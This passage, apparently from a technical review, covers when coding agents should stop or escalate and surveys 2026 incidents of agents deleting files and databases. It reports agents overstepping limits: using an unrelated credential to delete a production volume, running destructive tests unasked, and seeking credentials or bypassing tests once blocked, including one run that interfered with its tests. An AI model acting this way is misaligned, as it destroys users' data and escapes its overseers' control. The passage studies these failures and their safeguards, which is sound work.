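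With a total budget of 75,000 tokens, agents that continued every run solved about 5 to 8 percentage points more tasks than agents that abandoned the half these predictions rated least promising and started again. Continuing also used fewer tokens on average. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the code and leaves less of the budget for the second attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another system that passed the abandoned run's edits to the new attempt, which raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for a restart from scratch.

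### Keeping an earlier patch

Instead of stopping early, a harness can save every patch that passes a test and choose among them at the end. This protects against an agent breaking its own fix but saves no money. As the table above shows, the gain was small for Qwen3.6-27B, because the agent rarely submitted a patch that had failed a test after last passing one, and when it did, the earlier patch was not always better. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which damaged its patches more often, the gain was 2.6 percentage points.

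Kim and colleagues recovered five lost patches, which shows that recovery is possible in principle, but they identified them by comparing each patch with the project's own fix. A version that instead compared several parallel attempts solved 3.0 percentage points more tasks with GPT-5, though this could still be chance ($p = 0.08$). Saving patches is worthwhile anyway because it takes almost no resources and lets a person return to an earlier version if the final one is worse.

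### When a wrong release is expensive

Most of these studies weigh solved tasks against token costs and count a wrong patch as worth nothing. On a production system, a wrong patch can cost far more than nothing. Let $b$ be the probability that the patch is correct, $V$ the value of a correct release and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. Releasing is better than doing nothing when $bV > (1-b)L$, which means

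$$b > \frac{L}{V + L}$$

Suppose a passing self-test leaves a 70% chance that the patch is correct, roughly as in the runs that Yang and colleagues stopped, and a correct fix is worth $100. If a wrong release costs $50, the threshold for release is 33%, so the team can release the patch. At a cost of $1,000, the threshold rises to 91%, and the agent needs more evidence.

Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, treat each further check as a purchase of evidence. If a check accepts the patch, the new probability is

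$$b' = \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct})\, b}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct})\, b + P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})\,(1 - b)}$$

Approval from a reviewer like the best one described earlier, which accepted 91% of correct patches and 45% of wrong ones, raises the probability that a patch is correct from 70% to about 83%, still short of 91%. Three such approvals would raise it to 95%, but only if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. Running the same test three times would leave it close to 70%. Papamarkou and colleagues found this kind of calculation most useful when a thorough test takes a lot of resources and the checks that take fewer are informative but imperfect. When the thorough test takes few resources, the agent should run it every time.

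A gradual release lowers $L$ instead of raising $b$. If only 1% of customers get the new version at first and the damage shrinks in proportion, the loss falls from $1,000 to $10 and the threshold falls from 91% to 9%. Damage to shared data does not shrink in proportion to the number of customers who get the new version.

A higher $L$ also moves the best stopping point later. In Yang and colleagues' calculations, it has the same effect as raising $V$, the value of a solved task, because a correct solution both earns $V$ and avoids $L$. For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, stopping at the first passing test was best when a solved task was worth up to 300,000 tokens. At 10 million tokens, waiting for the fourth or fifth pass on the same patch was better. At $3 per million tokens, those values are 90 cents and $30, and a wrong release on a busy service can easily cost more than $30. But in mini-SWE-agent,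 waiting barely improved the results on 178 of the tasks, whatever a solved task was worth, because the agent rarely repaired anything after its tests had passed.

For a live system, it therefore makes sense to decide separately when to stop editing and when to stop checking. Once the tests pass, the harness can save the patch and block further edits while the agent checks it against another source of evidence, such as the old version's results on the same searches. If one of those checks fails, the harness can allow edits again and keep the saved patch as a fallback.

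## Stopping when the agent is blocked

An agent with a correct patch loses little by running a few more checks. When an agent is blocked, whether more effort will help depends on the obstacle. Retrying often restores a dropped connection, but it won't unlock a locked folder, and on a production system most ways around the lock are unauthorised.

### Four kinds of obstacle

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem called ImpasseBench. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and changed the environment in one of twelve ways. The changes fall into four groups that call for different responses.

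| Obstacle | Examples | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clears on retry (2 conditions) | A version-control command fails once; the sandbox rejects two calls | Try again and carry on |
| Prevents only testing (3) | The test files are unreadable; the sandbox stops responding after the edit | Finish and save the patch, and report that it is untested |
| Needs a person (6) | The disk is read-only or full; the agent may not read or change the source code | Check the cause and any permitted remedy, then ask for specific help |
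| False premise (1) | The reported bug is already gone | Confirm this, leave the code alone and report it |

No fixed number of attempts suits all four cases, because some tasks would succeed on a retry and others need a person. The agent often can't tell which it faces from the first error message. In ImpasseBench, a sandbox that will recover after two calls returns the same connection error as one that will never recover.

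Retrying on a live system also needs some care, because a command may have taken effect even though its reply was lost. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues had the harness retry automatically after one and then two seconds. It repeated a command only if it was on a short list of harmless queries. For anything else, such as an edit, it sent a trivial command to check whether the sandbox was working again, then let the agent decide what to do next. The automatic retries did not raise the success rate, because the agent already recovered from every temporary sandbox failure without them.

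### The point of sufficient evidence

To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, an evaluator has to know when the agent had seen enough. Chen and colleagues wrote a card for each obstacle, hidden from the agent, that lists the errors it produces, the observations that reveal its cause and any remedy worth trying. A program compares the card with each tool call and its output. The point of sufficient evidence, $t^*$, is the first step at which all the conditions hold:

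$$t^* = \min\{\,t : F_t \ge k,\; D_t = 1,\; R_t = 1\,\}$$

$F_t$ is the longest run of consecutive matching failures up to step $t$, and $k$ is the number required. $D_t$ is 1 once the output has shown the cause. $R_t$ is 1 once the agent has tried the remedy listed on the card, or from the start if the card requires none. A single explicit error is enough for a read-only disk. For a sandbox that never recovers, $k$ is 3, because the temporary version fails twice. For a missing package, the agent must also have tried to install it and failed.

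In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library that reads database queries. The source folder belonged to root, the administrator account, and the agent could only read it. Within five steps, the system had denied an edit, a file listing had shown that root owned the folder, and the system had refused a command to change the permissions. Together these showed that only someone with higher privileges could help, which puts $t^*$ at 5. But the agent kept retrying, tried to get around the restriction, interfered with the tests, and stopped only when it ran out of steps. The paper is inconsistent about this run, and its appendix puts $t^*$ at step 13, but even after that step the agent made 67 more calls.

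Continuing like this after $t^*$, when only outside help can remove the obstacle, is over-persistence. The opposite error is premature handoff, where the agent gives up before $t^*$ or before retrying a fault that would have cleared. The rule does not prove that the agent has no options left at $t^*$, so making a few more calls is not in itself an error.

### What agents did after the evidence

Chen and colleagues ran eight models on the unaltered tasks and on every applicable combination of task and condition, once with ordinary tools and once with an added tool for requesting help. This produced 19,371 trajectories. Each run had a budget of 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of runs with no obstacle or a temporary one. Even without the extra tool, an agent could stop honestly by ending the task, marking its work as unverified and giving the reason.

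With the ordinary tools, agents reached sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed a person. On average, they reached it at step 7.5 and then made 38.9 more calls. Only 20.3% stopped within ten steps of reaching it ($t^*$), and 34.0% used up the whole budget. When the sandbox failed permanently early in the run, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's later calls were exact repeats, compared with 5.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which made about as many calls.

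The table covers the obstacles that need a person, except in the second column. The arrows show what changed when the agent also had the escalation tool.

| Model | Solved with no obstacle (%) | Calls after $t^*$, ordinary tools | Budget exhausted (%) | Runs with an unsafe request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 11.1 | 0 → 0 | 4.1 → 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6 | 10.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.4 → 0 |
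| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6 | 56.2 | 40.5 → 0.5 | 4.2 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 59.5 | 48.8 → 12.2 | 18.0 → 4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 90.4 → 25.8 | 0.6 → 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 87.1 → 13.8 | 3.3 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0 | 21.9 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1 | 14.6 | 0.6 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Skill at repairing code does not explain these differences. The weakest model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, almost never exhausted its budget because it tended to declare the task complete and mark it unverified. The two GPT-5.6 models also stopped on their own every time, while Haiku and Kimi usually ran until the harness cut them off.

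### When unsafe requests occur

Chen and colleagues counted a request as unsafe if it tried to obtain credentials the agent had not been given, or to weaken or bypass existing tests, even if the system refused it. With the ordinary tools, agents made unsafe requests in 166 runs that needed a person, all of them after $t^*$. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents resort to unsafe workarounds because they persist too long.

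The timing alone only weakly supports that conclusion, because $t^*$ comes so early that about 84% of the calls in an average run follow it. All 166 runs would be very unlikely to fit the pattern by chance, but the pattern results largely from how $t^*$ is defined. With a locked folder, $t^*$ comes as soon as the agent has encountered the lock and seen its cause, and the agent has no reason to get around the lock before encountering it.

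Runs with no obstacle, or only a temporary one, make a better comparison. Chen and colleagues detected no unsafe requests in 2,448 such runs. There would have been about 94 if unsafe requests had been as frequent as in runs with obstacles that needed a person to resolve them. This is good evidence that being blocked causes agents to make unsafe requests.

An agent that persists longer also has more chances to make unsafe requests. In the sqlparse run, these requests came at steps 69 and 74, long after either estimate of $t^*$. But Haiku and Kimi persisted even longer than Gemini 3.5 Flash and made far fewer unsafe requests, while Flash accounts for 98 of the 166 runs. The actions a model tends to try when blocked therefore seem to matter at least as much as how long it persists.

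### Adding a way to ask for help

The added tool, `escalate_to_human`, ends the run and files a ticket that describes the obstacle, the evidence and the help needed. Agents also received instructions to use it for lasting infrastructure problems they could not resolve themselves. They gathered sufficient evidence just as early as before, but then made 17.5 further calls instead of 38.9. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after $t^*$ fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

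Part of the drop in unsafe requests is due to shorter runs. If the rate per call had stayed the same, the smaller number of calls would have reduced the number of runs with unsafe requests from 166 to about 75, but the actual number was 29. This estimate could understate the effect of shorter runs, because unsafe requests can come very late in a run.

The tool helped little when a package was missing, since agents filed a ticket in only two of 264 such runs. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Terra tested the repair with a stand-in for the package and disclosed this in its report, which is arguably better than stopping.

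The tool also led to ten premature handoffs, nine by Terra and one by Kimi. In each, the sandbox failed for two calls and then recovered, but the agent had already escalated with an empty patch. All ten agents were using the file-editing tool when the failure occurred. Terra escalated in 9 of the 15 runs where the failure first occurred during an edit and in none of the 87 where it first occurred during a shell command. Perhaps agents are more likely to interpret a failed edit as a lasting loss of access. In the 14 runs where Terra or Kimi continued after the same failure during an edit, all produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the hidden tests.

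Ten handoffs are few compared with the more than 1,100 runs that no longer exhausted their budget, but ImpasseBench contains far more lasting obstacles than temporary ones. Unnecessary handoffs would matter more on a system where most failures clear within seconds, so a harness there could reasonably require one harmless retry before it accepts a ticket about a lost connection.

### The tool and its instructions

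Chen and colleagues always added the tool and its instructions together, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of the instructions, without adding a tool. They applied the official fixes for 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the bug reports. The right response was to leave the code unchanged, though agents could still add tests or documentation. Given only the bug report, agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The next table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone under different instructions.

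| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5 | 88.5 |

Telling agents to investigate did not reliably prevent unnecessary edits. Under both instructions to reproduce the bug, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug was already fixed. It often edited the code anyway, unless the instruction had said that making no changes was acceptable. More reasoning effort made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

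The instructions in ImpasseBench probably accounted for much of the effect, since they also told agents that stopping was acceptable. They concerned infrastructure problems, and agents did not apply them to bugs that were already gone. Agents handled 10.7% of those tasks correctly without the tool and 11.5% with it. These rates are lower than those in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues partly because the agent also had to report that the bug was absent.

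Having an explicit way to ask may also make agents ask more often, though the evidence for this is weaker. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran Codex-5.1-mini in two harnesses. The model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run without asking. They suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. However, the harnesses differ in other ways, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked almost as often in OpenCode as in Claude Code. To settle the question, someone would have to test the tool for asking and the instructions, separately and together, on the same tasks.

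Telling an agent that it may abstain can make it more likely to leave bugs unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a wrong or incomplete fix. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of them when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when told that it could abstain. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An agent should therefore try variations of the reported example before it closes a report as already fixed.

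A bug report can rest on other false premises. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) lists several, including faulty configuration, faults in an outside system and intended behaviour. In such cases an explanation or a workaround is more useful than a patch to the code, which would at best hide the misunderstanding.

### Reminding the agent of its own evidence

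Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed a person. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the harness that checks the tool output for combinations of signs that the agent is blocked, such as a denied edit, a file owned by root and a refused permission change on the same path. When the monitor finds one, it lists these observations for the agent and prompts it to consider what work is still possible. It also offers a ticket with the errors and attempted commands already filled in, but the agent can still continue.

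They tested the monitor with that one model on 102 new tasks and five lasting obstacles, for 510 runs with the monitor and 510 without. When the agent escalated, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued with its remaining steps. With the monitor, the share of runs in which the agent escalated rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a correct repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

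Most of the gain came from the agent asking for help more often. Without the monitor, 83 runs received help and 39 of them (47%) ended in a correct repair. With it, 217 received help and 111 (51%) did. Correct repairs rose most, from 2 to 43, on tasks where the agent could not change the source code. The monitor gave no reminders when the sandbox was lost, because it cannot tell a lasting outage from a short one, and correct repairs on those tasks fell from 32 to 26.

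Chen and colleagues had also required in advance that the monitor not reduce success on tasks with no obstacle. The success rate on those tasks was 49.0% with the monitor and 50.3% without it, a result too uncertain to meet the condition. But the monitor didn't intervene in any of those runs, so it can't have caused the difference. The reminder and the prepared ticket always came together, so we don't know whether either would work alone.

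### Unclear requests

An unclear request can block an agent without producing an error. If a developer asks it to delete "the old branch" and there are three old branches, the command will work whichever one the agent picks, so it may not notice that it is guessing.

Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 kinds of operations work, such as rolling back a release or removing a stale branch. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target and how much damage a mistake could do. In the runs where agents acted, they did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time when the request named the target in full, and 8.6% of the time when it described the target most vaguely.

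Agents asked more questions as the target became more ambiguous, but higher stakes made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or production system. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an ambiguous target gives the agent something specific to ask about, which danger alone doesn't. The models they tested were small or older, and how often the models asked varied widely. Haiku asked in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

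Stakes ought to matter a great deal. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong guess, $a$ the chance that an answer would prevent the mistake and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

$$a\,p\,L > c$$

Suppose an agent's guess is wrong 10% of the time, an answer would prevent the mistake 80% of the time, and asking interrupts someone for five minutes. If a wrong guess leads to half an hour of rework, asking saves 2.4 minutes of work on average and isn't worth the interruption. If a wrong guess means spending an eight-hour day restoring a database, asking saves about 38 minutes on average and is well worth it.

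### Missed questions and needless ones

Recall and precision measure how well an agent asks for missing information. Recall is the share of the real gaps in a request that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool that supplied a detail when they asked for it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the details, and 9.4% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

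The scoring accounts for part of this collapse, because an agent had to find every gap to pass. Opus asked about 34.6% of the gaps in the programming tasks. If an agent found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all the gaps in a four-gap task only 1.4% of the time. The agents were also poor at acting on their doubts. In 45% of one class of Opus's failures, it wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

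Asking more questions doesn't help if the questions are poor. In *CONTRA*, a study of unclear programming requests, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 asked sensible questions but too few of them, with a precision of 59% and a recall of 15%. An older method with GPT-5-mini reached a recall of 37%, but only 14% of its questions were useful. At that rate, if each question interrupts the developer for five minutes, the developer spends about 36 minutes for each useful question.

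Fang and colleagues propose asking a question only if different answers would change what the program does. Their system generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups reliably produce different output. For the search program, a question about what "print no results" means passes this test, but one about an internal variable's name does not. With GPT-5.5, the method kept precision at 50% and raised recall to 37%, so it still missed most of the gaps.

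Agents that operate websites and desktop applications also ask many needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions and found that 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were about something the task didn't require. The answers can also mislead the agent. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024. An agent should therefore look up what it can before asking, and check the user's answer against what it finds.

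When a blocked agent should ask a question depends on what information it is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that an answer about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through a long task. An answer about an input, such as which data to use, stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that asked after the midpoint did worse than agents that never asked. On a production system, however, a late question is still worth asking before an irreversible deletion, because it can prevent the deletion.

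But agents can't ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus read only the request for a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also inspect the database. A sensible routine is to settle the goal first, inspect the system without changing it, and then ask about whatever the inspection didn't resolve.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about which questions to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question about information that was actually missing and penalised irrelevant or repeated questions. The model's recall, precision and success rate all rose, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks.

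A blocked agent should ask a question that is easy to answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard, has the agent offer a few options and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. On a live system, the default should be to leave things as they are.

### What a useful handoff contains

When an agent has to stop, someone else must be able to take over. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from the runs that needed human help. It judged that 74.1% contained enough information to act on. Nearly all of them explained the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had done, what remained and what it had tested.

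A model that frequently filed tickets did not necessarily write good ones. Kimi filed a ticket in 82.0% of its runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom filed one, but 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient. Terra, which judged the tickets, gave its own the highest rating, 92.1%. It did not know which model had written each ticket, but it may still have favoured its own style, and nobody compared its ratings with a person's. The ratings also measure only whether a ticket included the necessary information, not whether that information was true.

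As with closing reports, the harness can fill in much of the missing information from its own records. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example that lists the changed files, the last test command and its result separately from the model's notes on its understanding, its doubts and the recommended next action.

A handoff must also carry the limits that still apply. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how firm rules weaken as one agent passes work to another. The source record for each of its tasks states who can resolve the problem, which actions remain forbidden and which fallback is allowed. For the search repair, a complete ticket might read:

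```text
Blocked:    cannot write to app/; root owns it; permission change refused
Done:       reproduced the crash; found the cause in app/cli.py
Saved:      proposed patch in /tmp/search.patch; app/ is unchanged
Tested:     nothing yet; the patch has not been applied
Remaining:  apply the patch, run all 16 tests, release to 1% of traffic
Request:    platform team to give this agent write access to app/ only
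Forbidden:  restarting the database before the midnight export ends
Meanwhile:  leave the current version running
Resume:     when a test write to app/ succeeds
```

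## Destructive actions and the limits that contain them

In 2026, several developers reported that coding agents had destroyed files or live data during ordinary tasks such as tidying up or running tests. Most of these agents already had access to far more than the task required, so they didn't have to get around a restriction the way OpenAI's long-running model did. The amount of damage depended largely on which safeguards protected the data from a wrong command.

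### A path that leads to the wrong folder

On July 10, 2026, the AI investor Matt Shumer had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clean up files on a Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (an agent that the main one starts to do part of the work) ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes the user's entire home directory. Shumer stopped the command, but it had already deleted most of the files.

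Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the engineering of Codex at OpenAI, explained such deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The model tries to make the variable `HOME` point to a temporary directory, and then deletes the real home directory by mistake. These three commands are an illustration that fits the description:

```bash
export HOME=/tmp/review    # 1. make "home" mean a scratch folder
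./run_checks               # 2. do the work
rm -rf "$HOME"             # 3. delete the scratch folder
```

`HOME` normally holds the path of the user's personal folder, where many programs keep settings and temporary files. The first command replaces that path with the path of a scratch folder, so that the programs in the second command don't change the personal folder. Before the third command runs, the shell, the program that interprets commands, replaces `$HOME` with its current value, so the delete program `rm` receives only a path. The `r` option makes `rm` delete the folder and everything inside it, and `f` turns off confirmation prompts.

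If the first command is still in effect, `rm` receives `/tmp/review` and does no harm. But an `export` lasts only as long as the shell that ran it. If the harness opens a new shell for the third command, or a sub-agent runs it separately, `$HOME` has its usual value again and `rm` receives `/Users/mattsdevbox`. It isn't clear whether this is what happened on Shumer's Mac. With an invented variable name such as `SCRATCH`, the same mistake would have left `rm` with an empty path and nothing to delete.

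Other users describe similar mistakes, though each case rests on one person's account. Willison (2025) quotes a command that Claude Code ran in December 2025, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the home directory. Gizmochina (2026) describes a script meant to remove Python's cache folders. A misplaced escape character reduced the path to a single backslash, which Windows reads as the top of the current drive, and the script emptied the drive. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a user provides a log of a cleanup that relied on a similar variable, `TMPDIR`. The whole repository was gone about 17 seconds later. The user suspects that settings left over from an earlier program contributed, but the log doesn't prove it.

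A correct path can also lead somewhere unexpected. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. The environment contained junctions, which look like folders but point to another location. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that nobody could recover the file history.

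### The "honest mistake" and the fix

Sottiaux called the deletion of `HOME` an "honest mistake". OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and found that such deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access without its sandbox or Auto-review, an automatic check on risky commands. Sottiaux also promised further safeguards and said that such incidents happen "extremely rarely", in the same statement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026).

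The phrase seems fair for Shumer's case, since nothing suggests the model was trying to delete the home directory. But a mix-up over a variable doesn't explain every report from that week. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) recounts that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being told to. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) covers three developers, one of whom said the damage began after the agent had finished the requested task.

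The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI had already documented a broader tendency in its system card. The card describes the model looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking the user. Prompts that urged the model to be especially persistent made this worse. A developer who adds "don't stop until it works" to the instructions may therefore make a deletion more likely.

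By August, OpenAI had changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion before carrying it out. It had also closed a route by which full access could be enabled unintentionally. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, describes both changes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` and trained the model further against destructive behaviour.

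OpenAI's first explanation stressed that the users were in full-access mode, but some of them may have entered it by accident, which affects how much blame they deserve. Verifying the target should prevent many mistaken paths. It would help less in Lemos's case, because a test that empties a database may run on exactly the database the agent intended.

In another report from a single user, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger describes asking the newer GPT-6 Sol to restart a server. The agent allegedly wrecked systemd, the program that starts and manages everything else on most Linux machines, and lasertiger puts the cost at more than $10,000.

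### What a sandbox would have stopped

A sandbox would probably have saved most of Shumer's files. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, the operating system confines Codex to a limited area, typically the current project folder, and the agent has no network access. The operating system blocks deletions outside that area, whatever path the model supplies. OpenAI recommends giving Codex read-only access to folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to reverse.

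Vaughan notes that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approvals switched on. This is encouraging but limited evidence that these protections work, because users have little reason to post about a deletion the sandbox blocked, and few other people will hear about an agent deleting a few files inside a project. Sottiaux also wrote only that the deletions "most commonly" occurred without protection.

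A sandbox does not protect anything inside it. If Shumer's project was in the home directory, the same command could still have deleted the project. A sandbox can also fail to contain the junction mistake, unless it checks where a link leads and not just how the path is written.

The main drawback of a sandbox is that the agent can do less. Without network access, it cannot install a missing package or query a live service, so users are tempted to switch the sandbox off entirely. An agent that repairs production systems has to connect to them, so its sandbox should allow connections to the few services the task involves. The rights the agent has on those services matter more than the folders it can write to.

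### Production mistaken for a test system

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database while reworking some of its pages. According to the Russian security site SecurityLab (2026), which based its account on the developer's Reddit post, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` to compare the database's structure with the structure the code expected. Prisma manages databases through migrations, which are saved instructions for building the tables step by step.

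Prisma can work out what structure a set of migrations produces by replaying them in a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and started to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed users, reviews and nearly 130 records of software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Backups and other sources held most of the data, and the site was a personal project.

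Many people would have approved that command, because a "diff" normally just lists differences and the danger was in the address after one of the options. The database's own permissions would have been a better safeguard. If the agent's account had been read-only, the database would have rejected the reset even if the agent had misidentified it. Prisma would still have needed a database to replay the migrations in, so the developer could have provided an empty one with a separate account.

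Read-only access is a sensible default because much of the work is inspection. An agent can find the cause of a slow checkout without changing anything, but to fix it, someone has to grant the agent temporary write access or make the change themselves. An agent with read-only access can still do harm by copying customer records into a log, overloading the database with a slow query, or finding a password that gives it more access.

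The AI Incident Database records that the deletion in Lemos's case occurred during local testing. A test that fills and empties tables is normal on a test database. If the production password is not on the developer's machine, a local test can't reach the production database, however carelessly the agent chooses the test.

### A stray key and the backups beside it

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. According to *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, it searched an unrelated folder, found an old key for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and used it to delete the volume (the virtual disk) that held the production database.

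Crane had taken more precautions than most. The same account lists separate keys for staging and production, tests for everything, a review of every line and changes submitted only to the development branch. But these mainly control which code reaches production, not which requests the agent sends while it works.

The key's broad permissions were the larger problem. *Cursor + Claude Just Nuked a Production Database in 9 Seconds* explains that the key was created only to manage web domains, but it allowed every action in Railway's interface. Railway didn't warn of this when it issued the key or ask for confirmation before the deletion. The backups were on the same volume as the database, so the request deleted them too.

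Arthur, in *How Cursor with Claude Opus Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent deleted all the volume's backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, quotes Crane saying that three months of reservations "are gone", but also reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Crane published the story on April 25, before the recovery, when customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. Another copy of the data must have survived somewhere, though not one that Crane could reach that day.

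The deletion took nine seconds, the outage lasted 30 hours, and the data took about two days to come back, so PocketOS was apparently running again before all its data was back. Mallett is wrong that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic supplied the model, and Cursor is another company's product.

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote "you never asked me to delete anything". Crane presented this as a confession, but a commenter on the Hacker News thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, by jeremyccrane, objected that a confession from software means nothing. The agent's answer does show that the rule it quoted prohibited destructive `git` commands, while the deletion was a request to a hosting company. A written rule may not cover the damaging action, and even if it does, nothing enforces it.

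A narrower key would have limited the damage. With a key that could only manage domains, the agent could at worst have taken a web address offline, which is bad but reversible. Narrow keys take more administration, since someone has to create a separate key for each purpose, replace it regularly and remove it when nobody needs it. An agent with narrow keys will also be refused access more often, so it needs a proper way to ask for help.

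Narrow credentials can't prevent misuse of the access they grant. They also limit an agent only if it can't read any broader keys, because an agent effectively has the permissions of every key it can read. An inventory of an agent's access should therefore include keys left in old configuration files and forgotten folders as well as those provided deliberately.

### Seeing a change before making it

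Some tools offer a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it. dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* describes a case where this would have helped. A developer had Codex write a script that compared a company's cloud storage with its database and removed any stored files the database didn't list. The script left 34 kilobytes out of 3 terabytes. The data later turned out to be safe.

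A dry run would have listed almost every file, and the total alone would have shown that something was wrong. A harness can apply this check automatically, for instance by refusing any cleanup that would remove more than 5% of the files. The right limit depends on the task, but even a much higher one would have stopped this script.

Previews require an extra run and time to read. They go out of date if the system changes before the real command runs. They usually list direct changes but not the consequences, such as the harm to customers from some repairs in SRE-Marathon. Many tools don't offer a preview. When a tool does, someone should check that the preview changes nothing, since the command that emptied the Opus 5 user's database was meant to produce a comparison.

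### Backups that the same mistake cannot reach

Backups limit the damage when all other safeguards have failed, unless the agent deletes them too, as one did at PocketOS. They should be in a separate account, where the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them. Ideally, even the program that makes the backups can add new copies but not remove old ones.

The older the latest backup, the more data a deletion permanently destroys. If the shop takes 3,000 orders a day and makes one backup every night, a deletion at a random moment loses 1,500 orders on average and up to 3,000. Hourly backups reduce the average to about 62. They take more storage and some computing time, but are usually worthwhile for a database of orders.

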